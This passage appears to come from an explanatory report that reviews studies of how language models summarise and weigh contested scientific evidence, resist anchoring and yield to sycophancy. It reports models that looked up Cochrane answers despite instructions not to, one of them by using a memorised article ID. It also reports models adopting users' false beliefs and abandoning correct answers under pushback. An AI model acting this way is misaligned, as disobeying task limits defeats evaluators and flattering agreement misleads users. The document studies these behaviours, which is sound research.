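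| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries broader. Across the study, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted it, much as people think of something more when told not to. They tried only one wording of the request, and an instruction to keep the group, dose and period of each result might have worked better.

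The Claude models did best, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet still gave broad conclusions in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate in the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the Claude models because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference only narrowly missed significance.

The summaries that experts wrote of the same full articles for doctors were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Journalists or press officers might have done worse than these experts.

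A broad statement can be correct, and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified each one. A change of tense is often harmless. For example, "The Hubble constant is about 73" is in the present tense because the constant describes the universe today. Leaving out the method is a more serious problem for contested estimates, because the method often explains why two results differ. Many of the broad conclusions also contained words such as "may" and "suggests", so a program that counts hedges would not have flagged them.

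All ten models are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the test on current ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how models, scientists and laypeople interpret broad scientific statements. It raises the possibility that models overuse such statements because they overestimate the statements' credibility, but it doesn't show how often current models broaden claims when summarizing.

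### Comparing answers with expert reviews

Researchers can test the whole process against a systematic review, because experts have already collected the studies on a question, judged their quality and written a conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MedEvidence, based on 100 Cochrane reviews. MedEvidence skips the search and gives the model the studies that the reviewers used, as full texts where these were freely available and otherwise as abstracts.

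Its 284 questions ask whether a treatment makes an outcome higher, lower or no different. The model can also answer "insufficient data", or "uncertain effect" for cases where the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a firm conclusion. The best two of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, agreed with the reviewers on 62% and 60% of the questions.

Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they usually gave a more definite answer that looked plausible. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Telling the models to consider each study's design, population and quality of evidence did not remove this pattern.

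DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and on 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept what studies report without enough scepticism. But they used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed with the conclusion. If it misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing, and the model would probably misread it again in the main test. The figures for DeepSeek V3 may therefore exaggerate the effect of disagreement.

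SciConBench, the test by Jung and colleagues, requires the model to search the web and write a paragraph in answer to each question. It has 9,214 questions from Cochrane reviews, and the researchers add new ones every month. A program splits the paragraph into single facts and compares them with the review. Precision is the share of facts that the review supports, multiplied by the share that it doesn't contradict. If a paragraph contains ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the paragraph covers, and F1 combines the two as before.

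The published review is on the web, so a model can copy the experts' conclusion instead of working it out. Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that models looked for the Cochrane articles even when told not to. DeepSeek V4 Pro fetched one article's text from another database using an identification number it had memorised. The researchers therefore ran a second version of the test that blocked Cochrane pages, pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results published after the review.

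The table gives F1 for 268 questions from reviews published after the models' training cut-offs.

| System | No search | Search, reviews available | Search, reviews blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

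Every system scored lower when the reviews were blocked. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, or slightly worse, when they searched without the reviews than when they answered from memory. The filter may also have removed some useful evidence, but in a check of 150 tool outputs, it rarely blocked harmless material.

Newer models do better but still score low. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 with the reviews blocked. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95 when submitted as answers, but this is weak evidence of how well other people would do. The researchers did not test a second team of experts, who might also choose different facts to mention when given the same evidence.

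Jung and colleagues read 20 logs closely and found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 of them and mistakes in finding or choosing sources in 6. Some answers made "very uncertain" evidence sound more certain, and others gave effect sizes that appeared in no source. The ChronoEvo test of guideline updates showed a similar weakness.

An answer copied from the review would serve a user very well, so Jung and colleagues also tested three public products without blocking anything. OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, scored 0.522, Google AI Overview 0.384 and Google AI Mode 0.361. The share of answers containing a fact that contradicted the review ranged from 51% for OpenEvidence to 59% for AI Mode.

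These contradiction rates are less reliable than the overall scores, because an answer counts as contradictory if even one label is mistaken. If an answer contains 15 facts and the grading model wrongly marks 3% of facts as contradictions, it will find a contradiction in 37% of flawless answers. Two doctors who labelled a sample by hand agreed on only 69% of the labels for precision, so some errors are likely.

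### What correct weighting would be

In principle, the weight of a result depends on how much more probable the result is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. A result that is four times as probable if the claim is true should multiply the odds of the claim by four, which would raise even odds to an 80% chance of being true. Repeating the experiment with the same possible flaw should change the odds much less, because the flaw could have produced both results.

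Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how closely models follow this rule. They showed each model up to 16 real results from biology experiments, one at a time, and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to give true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones, but neither model's average squared error was significantly lower than that of a forecaster who always answered 50%.

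The models generally adjusted their answers in the right direction after each result, but by too much, and their answers changed with the order of the results. Training improved a smaller open model considerably, but the model kept only 26% to 70% of that gain in a field it had not trained on. A model may therefore need to know how much to trust each method in a particular field, and a general instruction to weigh evidence carefully can't supply that knowledge.

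Contested estimates are harder still, because experts disagree about the weights. Models, and people, may be tempted to settle this by taking an average. Three invented studies of the share of a town's residents who have an infection show what can go wrong:

| Study | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratory tests of clinic visitors | 8% ± 0.5 |
| B | Laboratory tests of clinic visitors | 9% ± 0.5 |
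| C | Home tests of randomly chosen residents | 3% ± 1.0 |

The plain average is 6.7%. Weighting the studies by their precision, as in the earlier Hubble example, gives 7.9% ± 0.3. A standard calculation that allows for extra variation between studies gives 6.8% ± 1.4. Weighting each method equally, instead of each study, gives 5.75%.

If clinic visitors are three times as likely to be infected as other residents, studies A and B imply about 2.7% and 3% for the whole town. This agrees with study C, and all four averages are about twice the true value or more. If clinic visitors are instead typical of the town but the home test misses two of every three infections, study C implies 9%. This agrees with the clinic studies, and all four averages are too low. Another clinic study would move the plain average closer to 8.5% but wouldn't help determine which explanation is right.

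Averaging works well when studies differ only by chance. If three random surveys with the same accurate test gave 2%, 3% and 4%, each with an error of 1 point, their average of 3% ± 0.6 would be more precise than any one of them. Averaging would also work for the invented town once someone had measured the difference between clinic visitors and other residents and corrected for it.

Until the disagreement is resolved, a model should report it: "Two studies of clinic visitors found that 8–9% were infected, and a survey of random residents using a home test found 3%. Clinic visitors may be more likely to be infected, or the home test may miss infections. Giving both tests to the same people would help show which."

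## When the question contains a number

A question about a contested estimate may contain a number that isn't the user's opinion. In "I'm on page 73 of my astronomy book. What is the Hubble constant?", the number is irrelevant and should not affect the answer. In "My astronomy book gives 73. What is the Hubble constant?", the number comes from a source and may deserve some weight. Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical answer to shift toward a number in the prompt. Researchers have measured it in language models with both kinds of number, but on questions with known answers.

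### From a roulette wheel to a prompt

In the classic experiment, described in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. They then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. That gives a shift index of 20/55, or 0.36, even though the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

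Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, turned this into a three-sentence prompt. The first sentence gives the number a roulette wheel landed on, the second asks whether the percentage is larger or smaller than that number, and the third asks for a best guess. Instead of sampling answers, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100% and averaged the answers, weighted by probability.

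This method can detect small shifts. If a model gives 67 for the Hubble constant with 60% probability and 73 with 40%, the average is 69.4. If a stray number changes the split to 50–50, the average rises to 70.0. A tester who samples ten answers could easily miss that change.

The original experiment may have been described in the models' training data, so Valencia-Clavijo left it out of the overall results. The other prompts were about different groups of countries or used different pairs of numbers, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. The higher number usually raised the average answer, by amounts that varied widely between the six models. All six are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

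Studies of larger models, including two that Jhang cites, disagree about whether better models resist anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami et al., 2025) found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2026) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they were told to ignore the number.

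### A number from a slot machine

Asking whether a value is "higher or lower than 10?" may itself suggest that 10 is plausible. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, avoided this by putting a sentence about a slot machine's number before each of 100 factual questions. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days and the slot machine's number was 15 or 49. The model chose from nine values, including the correct answer and both slot-machine numbers. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number.

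The table shows how far the model's average answer moved, as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest options. Because the options span the gap between the two slot-machine numbers, the sizes of the two shifts add up to roughly the shift index.

| Model | Low number | High number | Approximate shift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11% | +13% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14% | +20% | 0.34 |
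| Llama-3.1-8B | −4% | +4% | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6% | +2% | 0.09 |

The models labelled "Instruct" have had post-training and the other two have not, so anchoring doesn't require post-training. But post-training made the effect less consistent in both families. Both numbers moved the answer in the expected direction on 93 of the 100 questions for the base Qwen model and on 66 for its Instruct version. For Llama, the count fell from 85 to 58.

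The number of options also mattered. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had only two to choose from, it showed the expected pattern on 2 of the 100 questions, and high numbers in the question lowered its average answer. A tester who offered a model only 67 and 73 for the Hubble constant could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about anchoring.

### Confident models and unsure ones

In *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman report that confident models can resist an anchor (a stray number in the question) even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

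A simple calculation shows how confidence could have this effect. Suppose a stray 73 triples the odds of the answer 73 against the answer 67. A model that gave 73 a probability of 2% would now give it 6%, and few users would notice. A model that gave it 40% would now give it 67%, so its more probable answer would change. If a stray 67 triples the odds of 67 in the same way, the shift index is 0.05 for the first model and 0.48 for the second. Real models may not respond this evenly, but the same change in odds shifts the probabilities more when a model is split between the two answers.

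An irrelevant number in the question could affect answers about contested estimates, although this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. A model that has learned the literature on the Hubble constant well may spread its probability over 67, 70 and 73. Measured by that spread, the model is unsure even though it knows the field, and a page number in the question could determine which published value the user sees.

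Resistance to a stray number isn't necessarily a good sign either. If post-training has made a model almost certain to answer 67, the page number will have little effect, but the model will also leave out 73 every time. A model that usually gives both figures and their methods is probably better protected, because its answer already includes the number that might sway it. The stray number could still change which figure comes first, and the shift index would not detect that.

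### Random numbers and reliable sources

Jhang's experiment is more relevant to current products because it includes GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each of its 50 factual questions, the high number was 1.5 times the correct answer and the low number was the correct answer divided by 1.5, so a correct answer of 60 gave 90 and 40. The prompt labeled each number as either random or from a reliable reference source.

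Jhang also compared two ways of answering. The model gave either a single estimate or five estimates with weights that added up to 1, from which Jhang calculated a weighted average.

The two numbers in each pair differ by a factor of 2.25. On the logarithmic index Jhang uses, a value of 0.5 therefore means the answers differ by a factor of 1.5. Random numbers moved the single estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only a little. The table shows results for two open models, with the factor between the answers calculated from the index.

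| Model | Index, single estimate | Factor between answers | Index, five estimates | Factor between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 2.15 | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 1.17 |

Qwen3-8B, a small model that Jhang ran without a reasoning step, adopted the random number almost completely. For a correct answer of 60, its index corresponds to answers of about 41 and 88. Asking for five estimates greatly reduced the effect in Qwen3-8B but increased it in gpt-oss-120b.

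The figures in the table are only descriptive. Jhang published the hypotheses before the main data collection but did not formally test each one on every model. Qwen3-8B was only a benchmark and had no formal tests. For gpt-oss-120b, Jhang found no significant effect of random numbers on the single estimates and did not formally test the rise with five estimates. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Jhang tested both questions and found no significant effect for either. These results don't prove that the effects are zero.

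GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash had no formal anchoring test because their trial runs triggered a rule meant for models that already know the answers. This limits what the experiment can show about contested estimates. A model that knows the height of a mountain has a good reason to ignore a random number, but it has no single correct value to rely on when the literature is split.

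The models also differed in how they responded to the label "reliable reference source". Jhang warns against treating that response as a measure of accuracy, because the number with that label was always wrong by a factor of 1.5 and trusting it would have made a model's answer worse.

### Whether more estimates help

Jhang found in a later experiment that requesting weights can increase error, although the improvement in Qwen3-8B suggests that asking for five weighted estimates may reduce anchoring. The later experiment tested four models, including Qwen3-8B, on problems with calculable answers and no anchors. The models had to calculate a probability from a base rate and the accuracy of a piece of evidence in one task, and combine the success or failure rates of two groups in the other. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

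| What the prompt requested | Probability task | Two-group task |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic in steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Requesting weights added 2.75 points of error in the first task and 2.05 in the second. When Jhang ignored the weights and averaged the same estimates equally, the error changed by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights evidently led the models to write worse estimates.

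Several weighted estimates beat a single one in the two-group task, but most of that gain came from one model, Gemma 4. Working through the arithmetic was better in both tasks, but it helps little with the Hubble constant because no calculation in the prompt would settle the dispute.

Another of Jhang's experiments shows that reducing the influence of numbers in the prompt doesn't guarantee a better answer. When four models answered probability problems on a scale from 0 to 100, 31% of their responses contained a number that matched one in the problem. On a scale from 0 to 13, the rate fell to 0.8%, but the average error rose by 6.8 points.

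When a number is contested, a list of the estimates may be more useful than their average, because the list shows the user that there are several.

### Where the effect travels inside a model

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the number contributed to the model's output. The prompt has four parts: the scene, the comparison, the question and the number. Valencia-Clavijo ran all 16 combinations and calculated the average change in each answer's probability when the number was added. This contribution didn't always change in the same direction as the model's average answer. The method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can't show which internal parts are responsible.

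Owusu and colleagues did look inside their four models. A model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. They measured the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of the irrelevant number from the slot machine. A smaller gap means the irrelevant number is more probable relative to the correct answer.

They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributes to the change in this gap. To check the ranking, they ran the prompt without the number and kept the top-ranked connections as they were. They replaced the activity in all the others with activity from the run with the number. Suppose the gap is 4 without the number and 1 with it. If the gap is 3.4 in the mixed run, the chosen connections recover

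(3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8

of the difference.

The top 5% of connections recovered between 41% and roughly all of the effect, depending on the model and on whether the number was low or high. A random 5% recovered almost nothing. Ranking whole components instead of connections worked less well, so the effect seems to depend more on paths through the network than on a few biased components.

Low and high numbers affect the answer largely through the same connections in the model. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and those identified with low numbers worked almost as well for high ones. Post-training made more difference to which connections mattered. When the base Qwen model was given low numbers, its own top 5% recovered 92% of the difference, but the top 5% from the Instruct version recovered only 29%. A developer who found a way to block the effect would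 therefore have to check it again after further training. The strongest contributions came from the middle and later layers in Qwen and from earlier layers in Llama.

These results only partly locate the effect. The gap compares two of the nine answers, and its correlation with the shift in the average answer ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The four models are small and outdated, and they chose a letter from a list, whereas a chat model writes its own figure. The study doesn't explain why training produced these connections.

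The study also doesn't provide a ready remedy. The researchers could restore the answer because they had a matching run without the number and knew that the number was irrelevant. A chat product would need a way to determine whether a number is relevant. The study didn't test whether the same connections also carry figures from credible sources. If they do, blocking them would also prevent the model from using that evidence.

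### When an answer should move

A number from a roulette wheel should not move an answer at all, but one from a credible source often should. How far depends on how reliable the source is and how much the model already knows. Suppose a model's own estimate of some quantity is 60 ± 10 and a source gives 90. If the errors are independent and both figures measure the same thing, weighting them by precision gives:

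| Figure of 90 from | Best estimate | Correct shift towards 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A source with an error of ±5 | 84 | 0.8 |
| A source with an error of ±10 | 75 | 0.5 |
| A source with an error of ±20 | 66 | 0.2 |
| A random-number generator | 60 | 0 |

A shift of 0.5 is therefore exactly right in the second row but a serious mistake in the last. If the model's own error were only ±1, the correct shift towards a source with an error of ±10 would be about 0.01.

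The same problem arises in research on people. *Fooling with facts* (2019) analysed about 13,000 predictions by users of an app and found an average anchoring index of 0.61. The numerical hints usually gave past values of the outcome, which the paper cites as a likely reason for the high index. It concludes that the hints had too much influence, but the index alone can't show that, because a sensible person will stay close to last year's figure if it is the best available guide to this year's.

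Comparing a model's answers under Jhang's two labels helps to separate anchoring from the use of evidence, but not when the answer changes under neither label. In that case, the model may have learned the answer well, or it may be disregarding useful evidence. To tell which, a tester needs the model's answer to the question without any number, and its confidence in that answer.

When an estimate is contested, a credible figure in the question is often already in the model's training data, so it adds no new evidence. Suppose a user writes "My astronomy book gives 73" and the model moves its answer from 67 to 70. It has treated the book as a new measurement and produced a compromise that neither main group of measurements supports. A better answer would identify the measurements that the book's figure matches and include the rival value. If the book gives 50, the answer should identify this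 as an old value that later measurements have replaced. A new measurement with a stated method and error could justify changing the range, provided that the answer also gives its source.

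## When the user says which answer they expect

A user who expects the Hubble constant to be 73 can signal this by stating a belief ("I think it's 73"), making a loaded request ("Confirm that it's 73") or pushing back after an answer ("No, it's 73"). An answer that moves towards 73 in response to any of these signals, without new evidence, is sycophantic.

When a user states a belief, the substance of the model's answer should stay the same, though the model can add which measurements match the user's figure. If the user asks it to confirm that the Hubble constant is 73, the model can confirm that most measurements of the nearby universe give about 73, but not that the constant is 73. If the user wants the case for 73, perhaps for a debate, the model can make it and say that it is one side. If the user pushes back, the model should check its answer again, correct any mistake it finds, and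 otherwise keep the answer and explain why.

### How far an answer should move

Suppose a model gives a 40% probability that the true value is near 73 and 60% that it is near 67. A user then reports a new measurement of 72 ± 3, from a method that shares no data with the earlier ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, a result of 72 is about 3.8 times as probable when the true value is 73 as when it is 67. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

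(0.40 / 0.60) × 3.8 ≈ 2.5

Odds of 2.5 correspond to a probability of about 72%. This shift is justified if the study exists and the user has reported it correctly. The answer should still include 67, which has a probability of 28%.

Suppose the user writes only "I think it's 73". People pick up both figures from the news, so a user would be almost as likely to say this if the true value were 67. If they are 1.1 times as likely to say it when the true value is 73, the probability of 73 rises from 40% to 42%. A model that raised it to 72% would be treating the user's opinion as if it were a new measurement.

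*BASIL* (2025) describes a test of this kind. Researchers ask a model for a probability before and after it sees some evidence, use Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been, and compare that with the model's second answer. The test measures only the update, so a model with a poor starting probability can still pass.

A shift can also be unjustified even if the user turns out to be right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge an update by the support available at the time. This is the only workable standard for a contested estimate, because nobody knows yet who is right.

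### Where the agreement comes from

Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in 2022 with a test in which a user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. Models tended to choose the user's side, and *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that this tendency grew with model size and with training on human feedback. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in commercial assistants. They also found that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer, as did the models that developers train to predict people's preferences.

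Such a preference could strongly affect training. Suppose raters compare two answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the agreeing answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the training rule described earlier, with β = 0.1, a model that agreed with users half the time would end up agreeing 98% of the time.

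Some evidence suggests that users reward agreement. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) expressed more trust in the competence and integrity of a sycophantic model. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

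But human approval may not be the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. In the table, "opinion" is the share of answers that matched the user's stated view, and "pushback" is the share of correct answers that became wrong after the user objected.

| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After sample answers | After preference training | Finished model |
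|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Across these two tests and a third on personal advice, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest late increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

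This is good evidence that approval is not the only source of sycophancy, but approval may still contribute, since preference training raised Tülu 3's opinion score by 7.2 points. Results from three small open models are also weak evidence about a product whose developer trains it on feedback from millions of users.

### When the user states a belief

Estimates of how often models adopt a user's belief vary widely. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

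Most such tests need an answer key. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid this by comparing a model's answers when the user leans in opposite directions. They add a phrase such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case" to a question and leave everything else unchanged. The score is

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | user leans yes) / P(yes | user leans no)]

If a model says yes 60% of the time when the user leans yes and 30% when the user leans no, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means the phrase has no effect, and a negative score means the model is less likely to give an answer when the user leans toward it.

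The researchers tested six models on 500 items from each of three sets: debate questions (such as whether video games make children smarter), moral judgments of personal conflicts, and comparisons of two written answers. None of the sets consists of scientific estimates. On the debate questions, Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64 and Gemma 3 4B 0.66, so both said yes more than four times as often when the user leaned toward yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06. The effect generally grew as the user sounded more certain, and phrases worded as commands ("Consider that it's certainly A") had the strongest effect.

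Bhalla and Gligorić add one millionth to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. This can produce very high scores when a model never chooses an answer unless the user favours it. Mistral Large 3's highest score, 5.97, means that it chose answer A about 93% of the time when the user favoured A and never when the user didn't. If it had chosen A just once in 500 questions when the user didn't favour A, its score would have been about 2.7.

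They also tried two remedies on the debate questions. An instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models but made Llama agree more. The other remedy took the model through five steps, with ten worked examples:

1. Identify what the user suggests.
2. Consider the answer if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Answer as if the user had made no suggestion.
5. Weigh these and give a final answer.

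This brought most scores close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6's score for users who sounded certain fell from 1.40 to 0.02, though Gemma's was still 0.37 and Claude Haiku's fell to −0.37, an overcorrection. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence.

The comparison gives the five steps an advantage, because the models that received only the instruction had to answer in one word. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having room to reason. The idea is still easy to apply to numbers. A model could draft one answer for a user who expects 67 and another for a user who expects 73, and any difference in the reported evidence would be a warning sign.

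*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems followed by the user's wrong numerical answer, chosen to match a typical human mistake. Every model became less accurate, and accuracy fell most when the prompt also included a faulty justification written by another model. Because the study measured lost accuracy, it does not show how far each answer moved towards the user's number.

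### Whether the source of a claim matters

A model that adopts a user's claims may also adopt claims from other sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by adding a claim to multiple-choice questions and varying its source. The models adopted false claims from credible outside sources far more often than the same claims from users. They also adopted a source's answer more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

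Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But it made little difference whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. This counts against the idea that models agree only to please the reader. However, in both cases the models were told that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any effect of wanting to please.

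In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested a subtler difference in source. Models read a description of an everyday scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. They then received a new fact, introduced either by "Here is something else you learned" or by "Someone said that". For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion.

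GPT-6.1 Sol's probability moved an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction when the new fact was "learned" and 19.9 points, nearly 80% as much, when someone had only said it. In the formal tests, this hearsay had a significantly smaller effect than a learned fact in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and setup, with differences of 2.0 to 8.9 points.

The models therefore rightly gave hearsay less weight, but the experiment can't show whether they discounted it enough, because the questions have no correct probabilities. The experiment also didn't compare good studies with bad ones. A user who writes "I heard it's 73" is passing on hearsay about a number the model already knows, so the model should give it almost no weight.

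### When the user asks for confirmation

Asking a model to support or challenge a belief affects its answer much more than stating the belief does. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten topics, using 160 prompts, six models and ten repetitions of each prompt. In one condition, the user stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question. In the other, the user also asked the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief.

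The table shows how often answers followed the user's instruction, or agreed with the user's belief when there was no instruction. A model that always gave the correct answer would score 0.50, because the correct answer matches the instruction or belief half the time.

| Topic | Support or challenge | Belief only |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of a triangle | 0.750 | 0.490 |
| Gravity | 0.680 | 0.481 |
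| DNA | 0.629 | 0.519 |
| Human-caused climate change | 0.627 | 0.540 |

A rate of 0.75 is halfway between no effect and full compliance, so the instruction determined roughly half of the answers about triangles. Across all ten topics, the rate was 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.84 for Gemini 3 Pro, and more reasoning had almost no effect on it. Newer models have since replaced both.

The belief alone had no significant effect on the three textbook facts. The effect on climate change was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the test treated ten repetitions of one prompt as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are.

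The larger effect is only partly sycophancy. Half of the instructions asked for evidence against the user's own belief, so a model that followed those instructions was disagreeing with the user. The models also had to answer yes or no, which left little room to give the best case against a claim and still say it was true. Some models justified a "no" about triangles by pointing out that the angles add up to a different total on a sphere, which is true but doesn't answer the question most people mean.

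The prompt "Confirm that it's 73" could have a similar effect. The model could support that figure by citing only the distance ladder, without needing an unusual geometry.

### When the user pushes back

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted a user's challenge to their answer more often when it included reasoning, even if the reasoning was wrong. Casually worded challenges also persuaded them more than formal evaluations of their answer.

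*Not One Belief* reports that uninformative challenges led models to abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the effect depends on how much the model can write before it answers again. When the model has room to reason, even an uninformative challenge can help it find its mistakes.

Asking a model "Are you sure?" without giving a reason is also riskier the more accurate its first answers are. If the question made models abandon 10% of their right answers and correct 30% of their wrong ones, a model that was right 60% of the time would improve to 66%, but one that was right 90% of the time would fall to 84%.

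*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) found that sycophancy in response to rebuttals generally decreased as models became more accurate. However, Губайловский's press report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study in which agreement with users was one of three known weaknesses that had worsened over time.

None of this measures how models respond to pushback against an answer that already contains both figures. If a user replies "No, it's 73" to an answer that gives 67 and 73, the model has nothing to retract. It can say that 73 is one of the two figures and that the other is still in dispute.

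### How reasoning reaches the user's answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in it they can argue for the answer the user suggested. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences where this happens. In each conversation, the user shared some personal context, asked a question from a school science exam, and suggested a wrong answer. The main case study tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on questions it usually answered correctly without the suggestion.

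For each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko had the model complete its answer 20 times from the text before the sentence and 20 times from the text that included it. Duszenko called the sentence a "sycophantic anchor" if including it lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested that plate boundaries cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The model was leaning towards the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until it wrote a sentence that mentioned the village and favoured the user's suggestion.

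Duszenko found 1,462 such sentences in 509 responses, and Claude Opus 4.5 sorted them into six types. False rationalisation (plausible but incorrect reasoning) made up 41%. Another 22% treated the user's suggestion as a fixed constraint, and 18% expressed uncertainty but settled on the wrong answer. These percentages are shares of the marked sentences, not of answers, and they depend on one model's sorting of another's text. The total is also surprisingly high, at almost three sentences per response, because accuracy can fall by 50 points only twice unless it recovers in between.

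The estimate is contested, with good arguments for both 67 and 73, so a model could favour the user's figure by selecting only the true statements that support it. Someone checking the model's reasoning for errors would find none.

### When the user reveals their politics

A user's politics may also signal which answer they expect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this in 7,500 conversations with six systems. Scripted users revealed their views through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 10.

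About 1,800 of the conversations were about climate change, with users who ranged from strongly sceptical of the scientific evidence to strongly accepting of it. Five of the six systems held to the scientific position for every user. The sixth, Grok, accommodated climate sceptics the most. All six accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on political topics comes from policy rather than an inability to adapt.

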